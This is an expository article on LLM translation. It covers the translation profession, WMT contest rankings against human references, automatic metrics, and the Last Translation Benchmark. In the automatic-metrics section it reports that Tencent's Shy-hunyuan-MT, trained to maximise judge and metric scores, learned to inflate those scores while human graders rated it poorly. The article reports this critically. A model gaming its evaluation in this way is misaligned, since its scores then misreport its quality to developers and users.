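# Large language models as translators, and how far their abilities extend to other professional work

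## Translation as a task and as an occupation

Translation is the conversion of written text from one language into another. Interpreting is the same work done with speech or sign language. Machine translation, which is translation by software, goes back decades, and for most of that time engineers built the software only to translate. Large language models are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to continue and produce it. They translate on request, although nobody built them only for that. Translators have competed with machines for longer than almost any other office profession, so their experience is the best evidence of what happens to a job once software does its central task well.

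The occupation is small in the United States. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators* reports 73,900 jobs in 2025 and a median wage of $60,170 a year, compared with $50,980 for all occupations. Because the figures combine interpreters and translators, they understate any change that affects only written work. The wage figure also excludes the self-employed, who hold 28 per cent of the jobs.

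### What the job contains

O*NET OnLine's *Interpreters and Translators*, an entry in a US database of occupations, lists 17 tasks for the job. One is to translate speech or sign, and another is to read written material and rewrite it in a second language. Most of the others support this work, including compiling terminology, checking that technical terms stay consistent across revisions, asking authors what they meant, adapting software and its manuals to another culture, proofreading, and agreeing a fee with the client. The list doesn't show how many hours each task takes, and translating may well fill most of a translator's day. The supporting tasks still matter, because a client can't use a well-written translation that has the wrong product names.

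Choosing the right term requires knowledge of the subject. Barbara Leon, a legal translator in Spain quoted in Understanding AI's 2023 newsletter article *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI*, estimates that there are 20 or 30 ways to put the legal concept of a trust into Spanish. The everyday word *confianza* is wrong, and finding the right term takes some command of American law, Spanish law and the document at hand. Sometimes the text doesn't contain the information a translator needs. Marc Eybert-Guillon, whose firm adapts video games for foreign markets, often has a single word to translate, and may play an unreleased version of the game or question its developers to learn what the word refers to. Translation can also involve matching the original's layout, as MIT's *Translations* guidance tells people to do exactly when filing documents with the US immigration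 service.

A second person is then supposed to check the translation. ISO's *Translation services* (2015), the international standard for translation companies, distinguishes the translator's own check from revision, which compares the translation with the source text, and from review, in which a subject specialist reads the translation alone. Barros (2017) explains in *ISO standards and working processes at the United Nations language services* that the standard requires a second person to revise every translation. At UN headquarters, however, Barros found that only junior translators' work went to a reviser, and private companies with ISO certification described universal revision as one of the harder changes they had made. A "human translation" may therefore be the work of one person or two.

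Someone also has to answer for errors. Under the rule in eCFR's *Translation of documents*, a party who submits a foreign-language document to a US immigration court must include an English translation and the translator's signed statement that they are competent and the translation is accurate. The signature doesn't prove that the translator is skilled. According to the American Translators Association's *What is a Certified Translation?*, any translator may sign such a statement, and the United States doesn't license translators. In Quebec, by contrast, "certified translator" is a reserved title, according to *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026). Under the ISO standard, a company that subcontracts a job keeps full responsibility for it. The stakes vary by job, but 51 per cent of the workers in O*NET's survey called the consequences of an error "extremely serious".

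Interpreters do much of this with no time to revise. Simultaneous interpreters speak or sign while the speaker is still talking, which is tiring enough that they may work in pairs. Consecutive interpreters wait for a pause and rely on notes. Besides translating what is said, interpreters in hospitals have to keep confidences and be sensitive to a patient's circumstances.

### How machines translate

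Before 2016 the usual systems were statistical and translated a sentence as a series of words and short phrases. Neural systems replaced them with a network that learns the whole task from examples. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes one in which an encoder turns each piece of the source sentence into a vector, a list of numbers, and a decoder then produces the translation one piece at a time. At each step a third component, called attention, computes a weighted average of the source vectors, giving the most weight to the parts relevant to the next word. For a source sentence X with pieces x₁ … x_M and a translation Y with pieces y₁ … y_N, the network estimates P(Y|X) as the product, over every position i, of P(yᵢ | y₀ … yᵢ₋₁; x₁ … x_M), where y₀ is a start symbol, so each piece depends on the whole source sentence and on the translation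 so far. The system handles rare words by splitting them into fragments ("feud" becomes "fe" and "ud"). On isolated, simple sentences, human raters found an average of 60 per cent fewer errors in its translations than in those of Google's phrase-based system.

A large language model also predicts one piece of text after another. These models usually use the transformer, an architecture that Google first used for machine translation in 2017. The practical difference is that the instructions, the source text and the translation so far are all in one stream of text, which the model continues. Developers can also train the model further for translation. In *North Small Translate*, Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) trained a general model from the company Cohere on example translations, then on pairs of flawed and corrected translations, and then by reinforcement learning, with another language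 model grading the output. They say the field has moved almost entirely to large language models.

The most obvious gain is in the use of context. Suppose one English sentence mentions a river and the next is "It feels great to finally see it." In French the last "it" has to be *la* if the translator called the river *rivière*, and *le* if the translator chose *fleuve*. A system that translates one sentence at a time can only guess. Ataee, Huart and Popescu-Belis (2025) tested this in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models*, using pairs of candidate translations, one right and one wrong. Guessing would pick the right one 50 per cent of the time. A small specialised neural system did so 64 per cent of the time, even when given the French version of the first sentence, and GPT-4o, prompted to reason step by step, reached 97 per cent.

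Whole documents are harder to translate than pairs of sentences. *Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents* (2025) notes that some earlier systems built for documents took in at most 250 tokens (words or fragments of words). Language models accept far more, but *Loong* (2026) still lists mismanaged terminology and uneven style among their problems with manuals, speeches and literary texts. In the comparison by Kocmi and colleagues, which leaves out the very largest models, the translation service DeepL has the best long-context score, 56.5, while most of the language models score between 19 and 33.

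The language models' lead is much clearer in following instructions. In the same comparison, Cohere's model scored 89.7 for following a glossary, against 47.8 for DeepL and 38.1 for Google Translate. It scored 93.7 for translating web pages and data files without breaking their format, against 64.5 and 48.8. *IFMTBench* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on tasks with requirements on terms, context, format and style. Its scoring is strict in a way a client would recognise, since one missed glossary term or one broken data file brings the score for that item to zero, however good the style. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 92 per cent on single requirements and 85 per cent on combinations, while the smallest model scored 41 and 7 per cent.

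Following a glossary doesn't always produce a good translation. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) gives the example of a glossary with the same Polish term for "boot lid" and "trunk lid", so a text that mentions both comes out, in effect, as "both the boot lid and the boot lid". A human editor would change one of them, and an automatic metric (a program that scores translations) also rated the changed version higher, although it breaks the client's rule. A translator would probably write to the client about the duplicate term.

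Recent models can also write out their reasoning before they answer, but the evidence on whether this helps is mixed. Rajaee, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Reasoning Capability on Machine Translation in Large Language Models*, tested four models with and without reasoning on nine language pairs. All four had lower average scores with reasoning, by 0.3 points for Claude 4 Opus and 3.8 for DeepSeek-R1. The models mostly reasoned through the text segment by segment without revising. Training a model to work more like a translator, by drafting, correcting the meaning, improving the fluency and then revising, raised quality. Among older models in the French pronoun test, step-by-step prompting raised GPT-4o's score from around 90 per cent to 97 but lowered GPT-4's from 94 to 88. In September 2026 Kocmi and colleagues wrote that most language models rely on reasoning for their best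 translations, so developers have presumably got better at training it.

### Tasks, exposure and demand

Economists often treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks, such as the 17 on O*NET's list. *Exposure* is the share of those tasks that a model could do or speed up. Someone who judged that a model could help with seven of the 17, say written translation, proofreading and most of the terminology work, would put exposure at 41 per cent (published rankings use more elaborate formulas). That figure does not by itself show whether jobs will be lost. *Substitution* occurs when a technology lowers the demand for a worker's labour, and *complementarity* when it raises the value of that labour or the demand for it. *Not lost in translation*, an OECD working paper, examines which of the two applies to language professionals, using online job vacancies in ten countries from 2015 to 2019.

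The same tool can increase or reduce the total hours translators work, depending on how buyers respond to a lower price. If post-editing (correcting a machine's draft instead of translating from scratch) halves the time a translator needs per word, and competition halves the price per word, earnings per hour stay the same. Total hours then depend on how many more words clients order. The elasticity of demand, e, is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. If e is the same at every price, halving the price multiplies the words bought by 2^e. Because each word takes half as long, total hours change by a factor of 0.5 × 2^e.

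| Elasticity e | Words bought | Hours worked | Hours worked if 30% of the words go out unedited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.41 | × 0.71 | × 0.49 |
| 1.0 | × 2.00 | × 1.00 | × 0.70 |
| 1.5 | × 2.83 | × 1.41 | × 0.99 |

The same software cuts translators' hours by 29 per cent if e is 0.5 and raises them by 41 per cent if e is 1.5.

The last column drops the assumption that a translator touches every word. If buyers take a share s of the words as raw machine output and pay no translator for them, the factor becomes 0.5 × 2^e × (1 − s). At an elasticity of 1, any such share reduces translators' hours. At 1.5, hours fall only if s exceeds about 29 per cent. The share should include only text that buyers would otherwise have paid a translator for at the new price, which is hard to observe. The market analyst Arle Lommel told Understanding AI that the usual alternative to a rough translation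 is no translation, and in those cases raw output takes no work from translators.

The price of a translation can fall by more than the time it takes. Lommel put the price of post-edited work at about 60 per cent of that of conventional translation. If the work took 80 per cent as long, hourly earnings would drop by about a quarter.

Nobody can infer e directly from market revenue either. Lommel's firm, CSA, estimates that worldwide revenue from language services grew by 23 per cent after inflation between 2012 and 2022. If cheaper translation were the only cause, e would have to be above 1, because a price cut reduces total spending when e is below 1. But globalisation and a more diverse population also raise demand, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics notes, and the revenue figure doesn't separate their effects from that of lower prices.

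It is therefore useful to ask three questions of every study of machines and translators. The first is what the researchers measured, such as the quality of a paragraph, the minutes a translator spent on it or the number of vacancies. Quality can improve while vacancies fall. The second is which human standard they used. The Bureau holds that computers can't yet match human translators "in most cases", but the comparison could be with a hurried freelancer or with a specialist whose work a second professional has revised. The third is what followed for pay or employment, which can move in opposite directions. Understanding AI calculated from official data that between 2010 and 2021 the number of interpreters and translators in the United States rose by 19 per cent, while their median income fell by 8 per cent after inflation.

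## The WMT contest: how models and human translators are ranked

Since 2006, researchers have entered translation systems in a yearly contest at what is now the Conference on Machine Translation, or WMT. The organisers choose the texts and have people grade each system's translations. For most languages they also order a translation from a professional agency, and the graders score this reference translation alongside the machines' output. The contest therefore ranks human translators as well as software, and people who say that machines now translate better than humans can cite its results.

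*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 2025 contest, which had 60 entrants. Outside teams submitted 36 systems, and the organisers added 24, including general models such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Annotators graded translations in 16 language pairs: 13 from English, two from Czech and one from Japanese.

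### Choosing the texts

Because systems keep improving, the organisers looked for harder texts. They used a program that predicts from the source text alone how well machines will translate it. They kept the documents with the lowest predicted scores and removed garbled ones by hand. This selection should, if anything, favour the human translators, because the texts were chosen for being hard for machines.

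The English news texts were opinion pieces from February 2025, which tend to have a more complex style than plain reporting. The social media texts were threads from Mastodon, a network similar to Twitter, and the speech came from YouTube clips of 30 to 50 seconds. There was also fiction, but too little to select by difficulty. Each type of text totaled between 8,900 and 9,900 English words.

Systems received whole documents, or long openings of them, so they had context that sentence-by-sentence translation lacks. GPT-4.1 translated 97 per cent of the documents in one go with the paragraph breaks intact, but Claude 4 managed only 68 per cent and a small Llama model 27 per cent. The organisers gave each model its remaining documents one paragraph at a time.

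### Scoring a translation

For 14 of the language pairs, annotators used Error Span Annotation (ESA). An annotator reads a passage of about 100 words next to its translation, or watches the clip if the source is speech, and highlights every error. An error is minor if the style, grammar or wording could be better, and major if it changes the meaning significantly or makes the text very hard to follow. Omissions are marked with a special tag. The annotator then scores the passage from 0 to 100, where 33 means significant problems and 66 means insignificant ones. Highlighting the errors first helps the annotator keep them in mind when choosing a score, but the score isn't calculated from them.

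For English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese, professional translators used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). They labeled each error by severity and type, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a formula added up the penalties. Under the weights Freitag and colleagues published in 2021, the penalty is 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor error, 0.1 for a minor punctuation error, and 25 for a passage that is not a translation at all.

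Suppose a system translates the Spanish sentence *La reunión se aplazó hasta el jueves porque faltaban tres de los cinco directores* as "The meeting was postponed until Tuesday, because three from the five directors were absent."

| Error | Type | Severity | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tuesday" for *jueves* (Thursday) | Mistranslation | Major | 5 |
| "three from the five" | Grammar | Minor | 1 |
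| Comma before "because" | Punctuation | Minor | 0.1 |
| Total | | | 6.1 |

WMT would report this as −6.1, with 0 as the best possible score. Under ESA, the same annotator would highlight the same three places and might settle on 40, while a colleague might feel that one wrong word in an otherwise clear sentence deserves 60. MQM removes that choice but fixes how much each type of error counts. Five clumsy phrases lower the score as much as the wrong day does, though most clients would mind the wrong day much more.

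The organisers then average each system's scores and use a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the differences could be due to chance. The test compares two systems passage by passage. Each system gets a range of ranks, which extends up and down until it reaches a system whose scores are significantly different. Systems whose ranges overlap form a cluster. In Korean, for example, the human reference and two systems all have the range 1–3, so they form the winning cluster.

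### The 2025 results

The human reference was in the winning cluster for only six of the 15 language pairs that had a reference (Italian had none). The table gives the average scores, with the two MQM pairs on their own scale.

| Language pair | Human reference | Best system | Human's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 1 |
| English–Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 1 |
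| English–Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 1 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 (GPT-4.1) | 1 |
| Japanese–Chinese (MQM) | −3.5 | −4.4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 1 |
| English–Korean (MQM) | −1.9 | −2.5 (Shy-hunyuan-MT) | 1–3 |
| English–Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 2 |
| English–Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 2–3 |
| English–Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 3–4 |
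| Czech–Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.9 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 4–6 |
| English–Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 5–8 |
| English–Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 6 |
| English–Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 9–11 |
| Czech–German | 82.8 | 90.7 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 9–12 |
| English–Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 (Algharb) | 11–13 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system, or tied for best, in 14 of the 16 pairs. It ranked above the human reference in eight pairs and below it in five, and the test showed no clear difference between them in Korean and Chinese. Gemini ran with its reasoning switched on, but nobody measured how much this helped. The reasoning brought the cost of translating the test texts to $251, compared with $32 for GPT-4.1.

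This comparison is between one human translation and the best of about 18 systems. The median system did much worse in some languages, scoring 53 in Estonian and 46 in Icelandic. Language size doesn't explain the whole pattern, since the human reference also came first in Japanese.

The 0.2-point machine lead over the professional translation into Maasai does not show that the machine translated better. The professional translation scored a strangely low 9.6 out of 100, which suggests a fault in the reference or in the grading, and the four annotators hardly agreed with one another. Kocmi and colleagues call the quality of translation into Maasai largely unusable, and the systems often wrote Swahili, which belongs to a different language family.

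### What the automatic metrics got wrong

The organisers can't afford to have people grade everything, so they first rank the systems with automatic metrics. Their 2025 ranking, AutoRank, combined five scores for most languages. Two came from language models asked to grade the translations (LLM judges), and three from smaller programs that developers had trained on human ratings. For each metric, a system's score x becomes

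z = (x − median) / (best score − 25th percentile),

which keeps a few terrible systems from squeezing all the good ones together. AutoRank averages the z values and stretches the result so that the best system gets 1 and the worst gets a number equal to the count of systems.

Shy-hunyuan-MT, a seven-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Tencent, came first in AutoRank for every language pair except Bhojpuri, but in the human evaluation it reached the winning cluster in three of 16 pairs. This is probably because Tencent trained it by rewarding high scores from an LLM judge and from a larger version of one of AutoRank's own metrics. The model learned to raise those scores, partly in ways that don't matter to readers.

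AutoRank and human annotators can differ widely, as they did on Egyptian Arabic. Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first in AutoRank, but annotators gave it 3.2 points out of 100. They gave Cohere's general model Command A 74.0 and a version Cohere had trained for the contest 34.6, although AutoRank placed the contest version well ahead. The contest version uses one of AutoRank's metrics to choose among candidate translations. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of the Egyptian dialect the task required, and a metric that doesn't check for the dialect will miss this.

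The metrics also often disagree with each other. When Kocmi and colleagues divided the scores for each paragraph into ten bands, the metrics placed the same translation at least six bands apart in 24 per cent of cases. Because AutoRank determined which systems the annotators saw, a good system that the metrics undervalued could have missed human evaluation and kept its automatic rank as the official result.

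### Speech and fiction

Speech was the hardest material to translate. The best entry for speech translated from English scored below 90 in all 12 languages with ESA scores. This was partly because the transcripts, which another program had produced, contained errors. Systems could use the original recording instead, and annotators judged every translation against the video.

Fiction looks like the easiest kind of text only for the best entries. The best entry scored above 94 on fiction in eight of those 12 languages, but the median score for fiction was 74.8, behind social media (77.0) and news (76.3).

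The English fiction was also a single text, the first two chapters of a story by an amateur writer on the website Archive of Our Own. Each language had only one human translation, so the results depended heavily on the translator. The human version beat the best machine by 16.5 points in Estonian but lost by 14.8 in Serbian. The Japanese texts, two short stories by Yamamoto Shūgorō from 1938 and 1942, were closer to published literature. The human translation into Chinese scored −3.6, almost level with Gemini's −3.9.

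Counting errors is a poor way to judge fiction because, as Kocmi and colleagues point out, a translation can be free of mistakes and still lose the author's voice. Ferstler and colleagues found in 2026 that readers still prefer human translations of literary texts. The WMT scores are very weak evidence of whether a publisher could replace a novel's translator with a language model.

### Better than which human?

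The claim that machines have caught up with human translators is older than large language models. In March 2018 Microsoft announced that its system had reached "human parity" in translating Chinese news into English. Its graders had scored sentences one at a time, and their scores for the system and for professional translators were indistinguishable. Toral and colleagues soon pointed out that about half of the Chinese sentences had been translated from English, and that translated text tends to be simpler. The human translations were better on sentences originally written in Chinese. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk then asked professional translators to judge whole articles. The translators preferred the human versions, although their judgments of isolated sentences had shown no significant difference in accuracy.

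WMT has since dealt with these objections. Its source texts are originals, and its annotators, many of them professional translators, see the surrounding document. A machine that ranked above the human reference in 2025 passed a much harder test than Microsoft's system did. Doubts remain about the references, the annotators and the choice of texts.

The agencies worked under unusual instructions, which banned machine translation and the computer-assisted tools that store a translator's glossaries and earlier work. Translators had to keep the paragraph breaks and avoid adding explanations. The instructions don't include the ISO standard's requirement that a second translator revise the text. Kocmi and colleagues acknowledge that the references can contain errors and don't necessarily get the care of a sworn or published translation.

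The quality of the human references also varied, since a different sponsor paid for each language pair. The Russian reference looks weak. LLM judges gave it the lowest average of the 13 references they scored, and on the speech clips annotators gave it 49.5 points, against 74.8 for Gemini. The translators had the videos and were told to work from them, so a competent translator shouldn't score 25 points below Gemini. Systems that ranked above the human reference in Russian may therefore have beaten only a poor translation.

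The annotation also varied by language pair. One person did all the grading for English to Czech, and one for Czech to German, and the human reference lost in both. The two annotators for English to Ukrainian spent an average of 23 seconds on each passage, or 0.3 seconds per English word. That is barely enough time to read the source and the translation once, unless they had already read the source while grading another system's translation. English to Chinese, where the human reference did worst, had 39 annotators, but the correlation between their scores was 0.23, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

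In *Hy-MT3*, Tencent's translation team (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this spread by having ten annotators with degrees in English score 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100. The standard deviation of the ten scores for the same translation averaged 15.6 points, which is larger than any gap in the table between the human reference and the best system.

A large contest can average out much of this error. If the annotators' errors are independent, the error in a mean of n scores is 15.6/√n. For Japanese, with 378 scores per system, that is 0.8 points, so a gap of three or four points would be quite reliable. But errors that come from personal taste aren't independent. If one of two annotators dislikes a translator's style, that affects their score for every passage by that translator, and grading more passages won't remove the effect. So the small differences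 are less certain than the significance tests make them look, especially in languages with only a few annotators.

A researcher with experience of human translation checked the official Serbian annotations and found non-existent words that nobody had marked and correct passages marked as wrong. The researcher then regraded nine of the translations on 40 documents. Gemini stayed ahead of the human reference, by 87.4 to 86.9, but the human no longer placed sixth, as it had in the official ranking. Claude 4, which had officially finished above the human, fell to 63.2. The researcher also marked exceptionally idiomatic passages, which get no credit in an ordinary error count. These made up 4.2 per cent of the words in the human translation and 3.6 per cent in Gemini's.

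Some of the organisers have a possible conflict of interest because they work for Google, Microsoft or Cohere, which all make translation systems. Cohere staff graded the Italian translations, but Cohere's entry finished fifth in that language, behind four systems in the winning cluster, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

The contest's largest gap is in its texts, which included no contracts, patents, patient leaflets or technical manuals because the organisers wanted material that annotators could judge without specialist knowledge. It also had no translation into English. Outside researchers contributed some specialised tests, and the rankings changed. GPT-4.1 was joint third in the general Icelandic ranking, behind the human reference and Gemini, but tenth among the systems on legal terms from the European Economic Area agreement. An online translation service that hadn't made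 it to the general human grading came first on those terms. Another test used first-person product reviews, where Russian and Serbian often reveal the writer's gender and English doesn't. Most systems tended to make the writer a man.

The contest is good evidence that the best model of 2025 could match an agency's translation of general texts in most of these languages, but it provides no evidence about how the model compares with a specialist translator whose work a colleague has revised.

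### The 2026 contest

The subtitle of the organisers' findings paper for 2026, *Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale*, refers to two changes to the grading. "Contrastive" means that annotators see several translations of the same text side by side. "Dynamic" means that the choice of what to grade changes as scores come in. According to the task page from WMT (2026), this was meant to let people grade every submitted system, apart from obviously broken ones, so that automatic metrics would no longer determine which systems people grade. The organisers also stopped publishing a preliminary automatic ranking.

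In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested side-by-side grading before the contest. Their annotators still highlight errors and give scores, but in steps of five points, with fuller descriptions of what the scores mean. A score of 85 or more means that the text needs little or no proofreading, 45 to 60 that it needs substantial revision, and 20 or less that it needs a new translation.

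The test used English-to-Japanese texts from 2025, with ten translations of each, one of them human. Showing three translations at once cut the time per passage from 78 seconds to 54. It also reduced the average gap between two annotators' scores for the same translation from 20 points to 17. However, a translation scored about half a point lower on average when a stronger one was on the screen.

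The human translation did noticeably worse than in the official 2025 ranking, where it had been alone in first place. A different group of professional translators, with clearer instructions, ranked it between third and fifth of the ten, depending on how many translations were on the screen, and always behind Gemini and Algharb. Zouhar and colleagues left out the fiction, where the human had beaten both systems, but that doesn't fully explain the drop, because the human also had the best average over the other three types of text in the official scores. The side-by-side display can't be the cause, because the human fell behind even when annotators saw one translation at a time. One of the six human wins in 2025 therefore looks fragile, as do some of the losses.

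Developers have also started to compare translations within their systems. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes an entry that drafts several candidate translations and picks one by round-robin voting. The choices made this way agreed with human judgements much better than those made by more standard methods.

In 2026, the texts came with instructions like those a client might give. A system might have to turn a slangy post into formal language, follow a glossary, or translate a web page or data file without breaking its format. Failing to follow an instruction counted as a translation error. Some instructions asked for an emotional style, including stretched words such as "yuhuuuuuu". In 2025, the human translators had been told to leave out such stretching, so a fair comparison now depends on giving people and machines the same instructions.

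The other change makes comparisons with people harder. In 2025 the organisers threatened to reject any reference that a translator had produced by post-editing machine output, because it would bias the evaluation. In 2026 they encouraged post-editing, and planned to have no human reference for many of the 23 language pairs. A post-edited reference starts from a machine's choices of word and sentence structure, and the editor may leave most of them alone. If it beats the raw machine output, we learn that the editing helped, but not how well a person would have translated from scratch. Metrics that compare translations with the reference can also give higher scores to the system that wrote the draft, or to others with similar phrasing. The organisers' choice is understandable, because post-edited text is closer to what many clients now buy, but the new results can't simply be treated as a continuation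 of the earlier comparisons between humans and machines.

### Models of late 2026

The models in the 2025 contest are now more than a year old. Zheng and colleagues at Tencent tested newer ones in November 2026, including on 20 of the language pairs from that year's contest. They were evaluating Tencent's own system, with a grading program, TransRubric, that Tencent also built. Mao Zheng, the first author, had led the work on Shy-hunyuan-MT, which got high automatic scores in 2025, but human judges rated it less highly.

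TransRubric averages the grades of two LLM judges, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. The report also gives scores from GEMBA, an older grading method, with an OpenAI model as the judge. Each cell below shows the TransRubric score, then the GEMBA score, both out of 100. All the models except Tencent's and Microsoft's used reasoning.

| System | WMT26 texts | 64 added languages, to and from English | Mandarin to and from five languages of China |
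|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.6 / 83.5 | 96.6 / 89.4 | 92.2 / 67.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 89.5 / 81.7 | 93.8 / 88.1 | 92.1 / 71.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.2 / 81.3 | 95.1 / 90.8 | 90.6 / 70.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.1 / 79.2 | 94.1 / 89.4 | 86.9 / 69.8 |
| Hy-MT3 (30B) | 85.6 / 81.1 | 92.7 / 87.2 | 83.9 / 70.2 |
| Microsoft Translator | 66.5 / 67.0 | 79.4 / 78.4 | 55.8 / 51.0 |

DeepSeek's model leads every column on TransRubric, but it is also one of the two judges. On GEMBA, it leads these systems in only one of the three columns, the WMT26 texts. The gap between the language models and Microsoft's conventional service is too large to be due to a judge's preferences, but the order of the top few models is much less certain.

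There are reasons to be cautious about the large gain in scores for smaller languages. Tencent's new model scores 92.7 on the 64 languages paired with English, up from 67.8 for its previous model, but the 64 include Greek, Danish and Swedish, which have plenty of digital text, as well as truly low-resource languages such as Waray and Bashkir. In 2025 the WMT organisers refused to rely on LLM judges for Bhojpuri and Maasai, because nobody had shown that they work for those languages. In the last column of the table, the two methods differ by 20 points or more for several models on translation between Mandarin and languages such as Tibetan and Uyghur, so at least one of them is a poor guide to the quality of those translations.

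Tencent argues that its grading program, TransRubric, is more reliable than people. When TransRubric scored the same translation ten times, the standard deviation was 3.3 points, compared with 15.6 for the ten annotators. But this compares one grader's repeated scores with those of ten different people, and a grader can consistently make the same mistake. A better test is how often a grader agrees with experts, who revised the annotators' scores, on which of two translations is stronger. TransRubric agreed 59.9 per cent of the time and the average annotator 54.7 per cent, neither far above the roughly 50 per cent expected from guessing.

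The entries included no human translation, so these results don't show whether the newest models have moved further ahead of translators, but they do give an estimate of the errors that remain. Tencent ran its model on 5,000 samples of real-world text, including legal, medical and sports material. TransRubric found a mistranslation in 32 per cent of the results, down from 56 per cent for the previous model, and a terminology error in 18 per cent. It gave 41 per cent a perfect score, so an editor would have something to fix in about six out of ten.

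## The Last Translation Benchmark: texts chosen because models fail on them

WMT scores are averages, so a system can score well overall while consistently making a particular kind of mistake. The Last Translation Benchmark, released by Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues in September 2026, is a collection of short texts that most leading systems translate wrongly. Each text comes with a human translation and one or more verification rules, which briefly state the error to look for. The first release has 3,456 examples in 109 languages. The name is a deliberate exaggeration, referring to the fact that models have outgrown most earlier translation tests.

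### How an example gets in

A contributor enters a text on the project's website and writes a correct translation. The website then runs the text through up to ten systems, including Google Translate and several language models. The contributor looks for a mistake the systems share and writes a rule against it. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judges whether each translation passes each rule. A translation has to pass every rule for its text, and the average text has 1.8 rules. The text qualifies for the benchmark only if the human translation passes and no more than two of the automatic ones do. Contributors made about ten attempts for each text that qualified.

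A second contributor fluent in both languages then checks that the mistake matters and that an expert translator could avoid it. Texts that are merely ambiguous don't count. For example, "We looked for a match" could be about a fire or a game, so without more context, neither reading can be called a mistake.

One of the English examples is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Only men can hold that record, so the nurses must be men. The usual Czech word for a nurse, *sestra*, is feminine and also means "sister". Google Translate translated "the two new nurses" as *dvě nové sestry*, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol as *dvě nové zdravotní sestry*, and the other leading systems also made the nurses women. The human translation uses *dva noví zdravotníci*, in which the words for "two" and "new" are masculine too.

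Under the rule for this example, a translation fails if it uses *sestra* or a similar feminine word, and nothing else in the sentence affects the result. The human version uses *zdravotníci*, which means health workers in general, so it is slightly less precise than the English, but it passes.

### Pass rates

Zouhar and colleagues compared systems on 911 of the text examples, chosen for difficulty, for variety in the systems' output and for a balance of language pairs. They ran 29 systems, including 19 that contributors had never seen on the website, and had six language models check the translations against the rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 37 to 44 per cent of the examples, depending on which model checked them, and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28 to 36 per cent. No other system passed more than 23 per cent with any of the six, and Google Translate passed only 1 to 4 per cent.

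The entry rule keeps these figures low. An example is admitted only if no more than two of ten systems pass it, so the ten can't average more than 20 per cent, however good they are. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the verifier, they average about 11 per cent. The pass rate therefore isn't an estimate of how often Gemini would fail on a client's documents, and Zouhar and colleagues don't present it as one. The texts also average only 20 words, which is too short to test whether a system keeps its terms consistent through a manual.

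Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol came first and second, even though contributors could see their mistakes and wrote rules against them, which should have put these two at a disadvantage to the 19 unseen systems. The unseen systems also failed most of the examples, so the texts don't just exploit quirks of the ten systems on the website. Zouhar, Xu and colleagues (2025) had found something similar in *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts*, where texts that a language model had revised to defeat one translation system were also hard for others.

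The same model can score very differently on this benchmark and on a conventional one. Tencent's Hy-MT2 passed between 2 and 7 per cent of the examples here. *Hy-MT3* reports that the largest version of Hy-MT2 averages 88 to 92 out of 100 on FLORES-200, a standard set of sentences from Wikimedia sites, although language models did the grading. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon average 92 to 95 on the same sentences. The September results for the Last Translation Benchmark don't cover these newer models, or any Claude model later than version 4.5, so Claude's pass rates of below 10 per cent are weak evidence about Anthropic's current models.

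*Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models from Switzerland, added a few results in October. The 8-billion-parameter model passed 1.32 per cent of the texts and the 70-billion-parameter model passed 0.66 per cent. The developers suggest that the larger model is better suited to English-centred work. But these scores amount to 12 and 6 passes out of 911 texts, so the difference could easily be luck, and the benchmark is too hard to rank systems at this level.

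### What makes the texts difficult

Zouhar and colleagues classified the examples by what makes the source text hard, whereas most lists of translation problems classify the errors in the output. Two linguists labelled a subset, and a language model then extended the labels to the whole collection. An example can have several labels.

| Source of difficulty | Labels | Most common kinds | Example |
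|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the world | 2,328 | Cultural references, social conventions, slang | A Korean shopkeeper politely calls an old customer "grandmother", and the English makes them relatives |
| Choosing the right sense | 1,859 | Words with several meanings, usual word combinations | A conference "paper" becomes *Papier*, the material, in German |
| Differences between languages | 1,584 | Dialects and other variants, missing equivalents, false friends | The Hausa *marka-marka*, said of torrential rain, becomes "marked" |
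| Non-literal language | 1,430 | Metaphor, wordplay | A Greek idiom for a disaster, literally "go cry, Charalambos", becomes "Cry me a river" |
| Constraints | 323 | Images and sound, language of the output | A German error message has to fit in fewer than 20 characters |
| Unusual wording | 318 | Misleading sentence structures, deliberate tricks | An English sentence without vowels has to become a German one without vowels |

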